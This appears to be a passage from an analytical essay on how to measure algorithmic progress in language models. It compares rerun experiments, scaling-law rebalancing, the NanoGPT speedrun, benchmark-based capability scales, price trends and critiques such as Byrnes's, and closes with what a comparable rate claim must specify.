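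The gap widens because the two architectures have different fitted exponents. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 shrinks the part above 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5. With an exponent of 0.094, the transformer needs (3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.094), or about 26, times as much compute to do this (the match with the other 26 is a coincidence). The gap to the LSTM grew 4.1-fold, so the LSTM needed about 109 times as much, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.066. As long as the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute.

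Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of notable models, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 2023 and assume grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, it would reach about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in 2025. The shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

| Source of the saving | 2023 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725 times | 846 times | 68% |
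| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | nearly 10 times | 23% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | about 2.5 times | 9% |
| Total | 6,930 times | 21,400 times | |

The two innovations that help more at larger scale account for 89% of the 2023 total and 91% of the 2025 total. Most of the small improvements published over the decade fall in the third row.

However, the first row is a long extrapolation. By the 6ND formula, the largest run in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations, about 65,000 times fewer than the 2023 figure. In the published trend, the saving over an LSTM grows by 63% for each 4.2-fold rise in compute, or roughly as C^0.34, so it grows about 43-fold over that range. With an exponent of 0.25, it would grow only 16-fold. Exponents also vary a lot between laboratories. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 for transformers, which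 differs from 0.094 by about twice the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents that produces the result.

The largest models of 2024 were bigger than the "notable models" and used about 10^25 operations. If the same trend held at that scale, the saving over an LSTM would be about ten times as large as at 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

### How well to train the old model

The LSTM's settings matter about as much as its design. Gundlach and colleagues took most of them from a 2017 study but turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. This lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.066, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, more than the 6.28-fold gap between the two designs at that scale.

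Dropout was sensible for the small datasets of 2017 but harmful on a large web collection, so an LSTM trained exactly as it was then would have made the transformer look several times better. The fair baseline depends on whether the question is about the old design or about how people actually used it.

The LSTM may still be undertrained. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or change its slope. However, passages of 128 tokens favour the LSTM, because recurrent networks fall behind mainly on later tokens.

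### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The other large gain comes from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training text, without changing the network's design. With a fixed amount of compute (C), a larger model (N) has to train on less text (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow about equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

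Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving instead of measuring it. They assumed that the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues is exactly right, with E = 1.69. Putting Kaplan's N and D into it gives a loss L, and the best split reaches the same loss with

C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The saving is C / C_best. Their closed formula gives these values:

| Training compute | Saving from rebalancing |
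|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 times |
| 10^19 | 1.0 times |
| 10^21 | 1.8 times |
| 10^23 | 7.3 times |
| 10^25 | 46 times |

The two rules agree at around 10^19 operations, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and diverge on either side.

In their March 2024 version, Ho and colleagues estimated this saving at only 2 to 4 times for frontier models at the time. Scale explains part of the difference, since the formula gives 2 to 4 times only between about 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 operations. The old split used as the baseline probably matters more, because developers did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly.

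GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. For that budget, the Kaplan rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the scaling law above, the best split would have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. It would have matched a model that followed the Kaplan rule exactly with about one-eleventh of the compute. So the estimate of 2 to 4 times is reasonable for GPT-3 as OpenAI built it, and nearly 10 times is reasonable for a model that followed the rule.

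### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

When a compute saving changes with scale, its growth rate depends on the baseline. For example, a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year, increasing the training compute C by a factor of 4.2 and changing nothing else. The saving over an LSTM starts at 100 times, an invented figure, and grows as C^0.34. The saving over a dense transformer, which runs every token through the whole network, stays at 2 times.

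| Year | Compute used | An LSTM would need | Saving over LSTM | A dense transformer would need | Saving over dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 times | 2 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4.2 | 685 | 163 times | 8.4 | 2 times |
| 2 | 17.6 | 4,690 | 266 times | 35 | 2 times |
| 3 | 74 | 32,100 | 433 times | 148 | 2 times |

Algorithmic progress is 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, when measured against the LSTM, and zero when measured against the dense transformer. Both figures are correct, and no new algorithms were invented after year 0. The LSTM column grows because each increase in compute takes the developer further into the range where LSTMs do badly. With compute fixed at 1, the saving over the LSTM would stay at 100 times in every year.

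Gundlach and colleagues use the same two baselines and get the same two rates, 63% and 0%. They conclude that a fast rate measured against a fixed old algorithm does not guarantee any progress relative to current models. Much of what looks like steady progress from new methods could come from a few old methods that help more as compute budgets grow.

The zero result depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought cites two papers that contradict this. One reports a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20, and the saving grows with compute in both. If they are right, the yearly models would show progress against dense transformers too. That would strengthen the general argument that savings depend on scale but weaken this example.

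Forethought also compares the 21,400-fold saving with the 155-fold saving at a constant 10^18 operations. Over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, these imply halving times of about 7 and 13 months respectively. Spreading the 155-fold saving over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 instead gives 18 months. The paper's discussion section gives a saving of only 20-fold at 10^18 operations. This is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap at a loss of 4.4, since a modern transformer should reach that loss with well under 10^18 operations.

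The fixed-compute rate matters for predicting what would happen if developers stopped scaling up. The historical figures suggest that progress would slow down. Forethought gives an argument for the opposite view. With large compute budgets, researchers may notice new algorithms that looked useless in small tests, so the past rate at 10^18 operations may be a poor guide to research at 10^27. More compute can also make a method less useful, as in a paper Forethought mentions where filtering the training data helps with little compute and hurts with a lot.

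### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is another controlled record of progress at small scale. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. This target matches the loss of a GPT-2-style model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained as a reference. Entries may use about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its design, time and training curve, so anyone can check what changed.

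The records have cut training compute about 30-fold from a starting design that is essentially GPT-2's, from 2019. Participants could draw on everything researchers had learned since then, so the reduction reflects seven years of progress, from 2019 to 2026. That is about 1.6-fold a year, a halving time of about 17 months. Counting only the two years of the competition would give more than fivefold a year.

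The speedrun rate is almost the same as the yearly rate from the rerun experiments at 10^18 operations, where a 155-fold saving over eleven years also works out to 1.6 times a year. The match is partly coincidence. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the speedrun rate implies a saving of about 6.8 times and the reruns only about 2.9 times, because the move to the transformer came before 2019.

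Changes to the network's design, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, account for the largest share of the speedrun's gains, ahead of better optimisers and faster software. This ranking is rough, because many records combine several changes and a language model assigned each record a single category. Nearly all of the time saved comes from using fewer operations. Other improvements, such as keeping the chips busier, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, probably because the starting code was already fast.

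The competition's rules bias the measured rate of progress both upward and downward. Participants tune for one loss, on one dataset, at one model size, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. However, the savings are only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fixed hardware keeps chip improvements out of the result but favors methods that suit eight H100s. As runs get shorter, start-up and data loading take up a larger share of the measured time.

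However, the size limit and fixed text prevent participants from saving compute by changing the balance of model size and data or by choosing better training text. A rough estimate that includes both raises the total from 30 to about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. That estimate depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, which outsiders know only approximately. It also matches models by their accuracy on HellaSwag instead of their loss, and the newer text may simply resemble that test more closely.

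### Controlled reruns against fits to published results

Reruns remove most of the problems that affect published perplexity scores. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, every model sees the same text, split into the same tokens, in passages of the same length, and the effect of each change can be measured separately. But a rerun covers only the innovations that the researchers chose, at model sizes they could train on their hardware, in this case eight V100 chips, a type released in 2017. Perplexity handles differences in training text and tokenizers badly, so the researchers either take the effects of those differences from the literature or leave them out of the total.

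The fit by Ho and colleagues includes the effect of everything developers changed, even minor tuning that no one would think to test separately, and its data extend to much larger models. But if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows over time, fitting a formula with one constant yearly rate will count some of the benefit of scale as progress over time.

The variants that Ho and colleagues fitted with changing exponents don't rule this out. They explained 88–91% of the variation in loss, against about 91% for the preferred formula, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the saving is constant or grows.

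The two approaches give fairly similar totals. The reruns show a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with a halving time of about 10 months, and the fit gives a 22,000-fold gain and 8 months. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the factor of 3.2 between them. I am more cautious about the agreement, because both totals are extrapolations and nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 operations.

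Independent evidence at intermediate scales suggests a smaller gap than Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. They calculate that the transformer gave a 91-fold saving in 2017, when notable models used about 2 × 10^18 operations according to their trend. They also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of a 20- to 50-fold saving at around 10^19 operations, where a growing saving should already be larger than 91-fold. Training well-tuned LSTMs at 10^19 operations, about 50 times the compute of the largest run so far, would show whether the gap keeps widening at the predicted rate.

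## Comparing progress across tasks

The perplexity scores behind the eight-month estimate imply that the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The longest advertised context windows, measured in the number of tokens a model accepts, grew by a factor of about 30 a year, but this comparison does not hold accuracy or anything else fixed.

### Converting tokens into compute

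Converting growth in one quantity into growth in another requires an elasticity, the percentage by which the second changes when the first rises by one percent. If compute grows as length^ε, where ε is the elasticity, a thirtyfold increase in length corresponds to 30^ε times the compute. That is 1.4 times the compute at an elasticity of 0.1, 5.5 times at 0.5, 30 times at 1 and 900 times at 2. The two headline rates would agree at an elasticity of 0.32, but there is no particular reason to expect that value.

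One way to estimate the elasticity is to calculate how many more operations ordinary attention needs as the context grows. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, training operations per token are proportional to 1 + x, where x is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. The elasticity is then x / (1 + x). For a width of 8,192, it rises from 0.04 at 4,096 tokens to 0.91 at a million.

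Another way to compare progress is to ask how much extra training compute would lower perplexity as much as the longer context does. The calculation uses the curve from Xiong and colleagues, in which each doubling of the context removes 30% of the loss above a floor. The last two rows of the table assume a loss of 1.70 at 4,096 tokens, as in the earlier invented example, and vary the floor and the exponent that relates loss to compute.

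| Conversion of a thirtyfold longer context | Assumption | Equivalent compute | Average elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per training token | Starting at 4,096 tokens | 2.2 times | 0.23 |
| Operations per training token | Starting at 32,768 tokens | 8.3 times | 0.62 |
| Operations per training token | Starting at 1 million tokens | 27 times | 0.97 |
| Compute for the same perplexity | Floor 1.50, exponent 0.025 | 60 times | 1.20 |
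| Compute for the same perplexity | Floor 1.65, exponent 0.05 | 1.6 times | 0.14 |

The same growth in tokens is therefore equivalent to anywhere from 1.6 to 60 times the compute, and none of these assumptions is unreasonable.

Even a correct conversion would not give a rate of algorithmic progress, because the developer may have used more compute to achieve part of the increase in context length. If ordinary attention needs 8.3 times as many operations per token and the developer used 5 times as many, better methods account for a factor of only about 1.7. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used. The calculation also assumes that the old method could use the longer context, but Llama 2's original position encoding could not.

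### Problem size in classical algorithms

A rate of progress for exact algorithms, such as those that sort a list, means little unless the problem size is given. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as the 18 methods for sorting by comparison. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the input size, n.

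In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. Both figures equal n / log₂ n, where n is the number of items, because a method whose steps grow with the logarithm of n replaced one whose steps grow in proportion to n. The algorithms and their dates are the same for both sizes, so the yearly rate of improvement also depends on n.

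Sherry and Thompson calculated yearly rates for 110 families and compared them with the growth in chip performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. Just under half of the families barely improved even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, so the median describes few of them well.

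This method ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that needs 50n steps counts as better than one that needs n² steps, even though it is slower for any n below 50. To check whether this matters, the researchers reconstructed full step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the measured improvements hardly changed. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, because its best-known theoretical methods have such large constants that nobody uses them.

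Neural networks show a similar dependence on size. In the rerun experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a literature review and small tests in which a University of Chicago team found that researchers could not have developed the largest past advances at small scale and then scaled them up.

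### Is context length a problem size?

Context length resembles the problem size n in that the saving from sparse attention grows with it. In Subquadratic's own figures, the saving over ordinary attention rises from 23 times at 128,000 tokens to 575 times at four million, a 25-fold increase for a 31-fold increase in length.

If that pattern holds for shorter inputs, the two methods would break even at roughly 6,000 tokens, and the new one would need more operations below that length. It would therefore appear to be a regression on the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used. A compute-saving rate for long inputs must be reported with the input length, just as a rate for sorting must be reported with the size of the list.

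The advertised context window is a different quantity, the largest n that the developer allows. The sorting equivalent would be the longest list a program accepts, which does not show how many steps the program takes on a list of a given length.

Language models also differ from sorting algorithms in that their answers can be wrong. Every algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's collection gives an exact answer, so two of them can differ only in the resources they use. Two language models reading the same million tokens can differ in both resources and accuracy. Length alone also doesn't determine how hard the task is, since finding one sentence in a document is a different problem from following the plot of a novel of the same length. So context length can serve as a problem size only after a researcher has also fixed a task and an accuracy.

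### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A general rate of progress for language models is also hard to measure, because each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near the maximum on an easy one. Epoch AI once built a forecasting tool that multiplies the ImageNet rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress in other kinds of models might be faster or slower.

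*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. The formula behind it is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took different tests become comparable as long as enough other models link the tests. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

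The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k acts as an elasticity, converting compute into capability. The term b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k).

The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mostly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies algorithmic progress of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times a year. Across the three generations, the estimates of progress and their confidence intervals range from 1 to 50 times a year.

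A small change in k has a large effect. With Δb held at 0.30, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly factor from 4.5 to 12. The published gap is wider still, because a smaller k also credits less of the models' improvement to compute and more to algorithms:

| Choice | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6 times |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4 times |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20 times |
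| Models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable | 9 times |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7 times |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times |
| Direct comparison of similar models, median | 10 times |

The direct comparisons alone range from 2 to 400 times. The researchers consider the main estimate more reliable than these checks, but they can't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a different slope.

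The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress saves the same share of compute at every capability level. The researchers say that the saving might be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but that they have too little data to test this. The scale includes some long-context ability because one of the 38 benchmarks is Fiction.liveBench at 16,000 tokens, but that benchmark has little influence on the total and gives no separate rate of progress for long inputs.

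### How fast other developers catch up

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the threshold method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after a developer has first reached it. It can be faster than progress among the most capable models because later developers know the capability is achievable and can train on text generated by the first model.

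For each index score from 5 upwards, in steps of five, Scher took the first model in his data to reach that score as the baseline. He then fitted a line through the later models that each reached it with less training compute than any before. The baseline sometimes scored far higher than required. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the baseline for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lack a compute estimate or an index score. Using such a strong model as the baseline makes the compute savings at the low scores look larger than they were.

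Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. However, the newer model reasons before answering, so it writes many more tokens and costs more to run. Before instruction and reasoning training, the two models were about equally capable.

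Scher's best guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, based on his median of 16, his weighted average of 60 and earlier work. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, thought the method overstates progress because developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models are more likely to reason before answering. But he agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catch-up progress.

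Scher and Shah disagreed sharply about the method but made nearly the same forecast for 29 September 2026. A year before that date, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached an index score of 65.9 with 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that the fewest operations used by any model to reach 65 would by then be about 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Checking these forecasts would require scores from the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

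### The price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of using a model rather than training it. It multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

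They regressed the logarithm of the price on the score and the date, so the date's coefficient gives the yearly fall in price at a fixed score. Their main sample left out any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price. In the March 2026 revision, prices in that sample fell by factors of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The 90% interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes a factor of 1, meaning no progress.

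Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, the estimate uses only open-weight models, which any hosting company can run, so that prices stay close to costs. This gave factors of 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware left about 3.2 and 3.3, the source of the headline figure of 3 times a year.

The divisor is slightly doubtful because it corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in the cost of computation, while the Epoch AI trend that the team cites is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.5 and 3.6.

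The choice of sample matters far more. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of about 1.2 a year, but hardware became cheaper at a faster rate, so by this method there was no algorithmic gain. The threshold matters too. Before any adjustment, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

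The price of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. In the main sample for GPQA Diamond, controlling for price in the regression roughly halves the yearly trend in scores. The rest of the original trend is associated with higher spending on each answer.

| | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scher | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Index of ten benchmarks | GPQA Diamond and AIME |
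| Threshold | Every capability, with an equal saving assumed | Index scores in steps of five | Every score, with an equal saving assumed |
| Baseline | Most capable models at each date | First model in the data to reach each score | Earlier open-weight models that beat older ones on price or score |
| What falls | Training compute | Training compute | Price of running the benchmark, adjusted for hardware |
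| Yearly factor | 6 (1 to 50) | 16 to 60 | about 3 |

### Three estimates near 3 to 4 times a year

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, starts from three estimates that seem to confirm one another. The first is an eight-month halving time for perplexity. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold improvement a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The third is the threefold improvement a year from *The Price of Progress*, which is a halving time of 7.5 months. Byrnes argues that the agreement is misleading because each estimate measures something different, and he doubts that the first two are accurate even for what they measure.

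He objects to the perplexity figure because the rerun experiments suggest that a few old methods, which help more as models grow, account for much of the measured saving.

Amodei's figure of 4 times a year is for training. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000 times, and Byrnes can't find improvements of that size. He suspects that the figure includes some gains twice. In his example, a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, a larger cluster lowers this to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the chips are only back to their original 60%, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 overstates the total gain.

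He accepts the price figure and attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. As the large models improve, the small models trained on them improve too, and a cheap model reaches scores that once required an expensive one.

Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, total less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts methods that make long contexts possible in a separate category. He thinks they are probably very important but knows of no figure for their effect, so his account doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the elasticity.

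He checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training cost fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, roughly 600-fold. Byrnes offers one possible split into 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 times from learning algorithms, 2.5 times from faster software and 8 times from better data. Depending on which factors count as progress, the same saving then gives three yearly rates:

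| What counts | Total saving | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including hardware | 600 times | 2.5 |
| Algorithms, software and data | 100 times | 1.9 |
| Learning algorithms only | 5 times | 1.3 |

The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But the arithmetic supports his main point, since changing only the definition raises the rate from 1.3 to 2.5.

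One critic collected figures showing that large training runs achieved from 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 to 55% in 2024. This less than twofold difference suggested that better software could not have contributed a factor of up to 20, as Byrnes had written in his first version. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote that part. The same critic listed 15 innovations that the rerun experiments left out, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave a gain of about a factor of 2. One of the experimenters replied that they wanted to explain the estimate for 2012 to mid-2023, so later innovations were outside their scope. Byrnes raised his own guess from 3–5 times to 10 times.

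The critic also noted that Gopher, from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag score as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, though no published algorithm obviously explains the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developer had trained it on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither could show which explanation was right. The example is difficult for either of them to use in comparing rates of progress, because the older model was the more efficient one.

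Another objection was that the perplexity data since 2018 include models of many sizes from many years, so a fit could in principle separate the effect of scale from that of time. Byrnes replied that he wasn't accusing Ho and colleagues of a mistake, only of using a procedure whose result is easy to misread. A commenter noted that Amodei had given 4 times as the current rate, not as an average over seven years.

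Anson Ho, first author of both the perplexity study and the Rosetta Stone paper, largely accepts that savings depend on scale. Writing for Epoch AI soon after Byrnes, he still gave a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, for all training compute including post-training. He thinks better data probably explains much of this gain. He also notes that models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale. On his view, the estimates near 3 are too low for current models.

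Byrnes is right that the match between the three figures doesn't confirm them, since the training compute saved at equal perplexity is a different quantity from the price of an answer at equal accuracy. The figures could still be correct, and his estimate of 30% a year covers a narrower category than any of them.

### Why perplexity misses post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on next-token prediction. It includes training on examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text, including the writers' mistakes, whereas task benchmarks measure whether the model's answers are correct.

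Training can make a model answer questions more accurately while making it worse at predicting text. Suppose that people on a web forum answer a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise give the same wrong answer. A model that predicts the forum well gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. After training on checked solutions, it gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 30% to 90%. But on the forum text, its average loss on the answer token rises from 0.61 to 1.64, and its perplexity from 1.8 to 5.2.

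Post-training can also teach a model to reason before answering, which a perplexity test doesn't let it do. Because of both effects, the eight-month estimate misses nearly all the gains from post-training, a major source of recent improvement.

Scores on task benchmarks reflect gains from post-training, but compute estimates often leave out the compute it used. If one model needs 10 units of pre-training compute and a newer one reaches the same score with 2 units of pre-training and 2 of post-training, the saving is 2.5-fold, but counting only pre-training gives a fivefold saving. Scher's compute estimates generally leave out post-training, which he thinks used under 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models, though not for some, such as Grok 4. Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about post-training compute to fit a reliable trend.

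Comparisons of distilled models can also leave out the compute used to train the original model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This cuts training compute more than 30-fold for someone who already has BERT, but saves nothing if BERT must be trained first.

People nevertheless use the perplexity rate for capability in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Ho and colleagues' figure of 3 times a year as the rate at which the compute needed to train any given capability falls. Suppose inspectors watch for training runs above 10^26 operations because a dangerous capability takes that much compute. After three years at 3 times a year, the capability would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations. At Scher's median of 16 times a year, it would take 2.4 × 10^22, about 150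 times fewer.

### What a comparable claim must state

To compare two rates, a reader needs the benchmark, the metric, the threshold, the baseline, the period and the resources held fixed. Filling these in for the two rates that opened this comparison shows where the second has gaps:

| | Perplexity rate | Context-window rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank | None |
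| Metric | Perplexity | Tokens accepted |
| Threshold | Any loss, with an equal saving assumed | None |
| Baseline | Typical published models of earlier years | Earlier models with the longest windows |
| Period | 2012 to 2023 | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 |
| Held fixed | Loss, while training compute falls | Nothing |
| Yearly factor | About 3 | About 30 |

The resources need the most care, because using less of one can mean using more of another. Researchers reporting training compute should state whether it includes post-training and the training of any model that supplied data, and how much compute the model may use per answer. Those reporting a change in price should state whether they have removed the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins and, for long inputs, give the length.

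A comparable claim about context length might read: "In June 2026, a model could answer a fixed set of questions about million-token documents with 80% accuracy using X times fewer operations than the most efficient model of June 2025, with no more total training compute." X could then be compared with a reduction in compute per answer on short questions, but not with the perplexity rate, which is a reduction in training compute.
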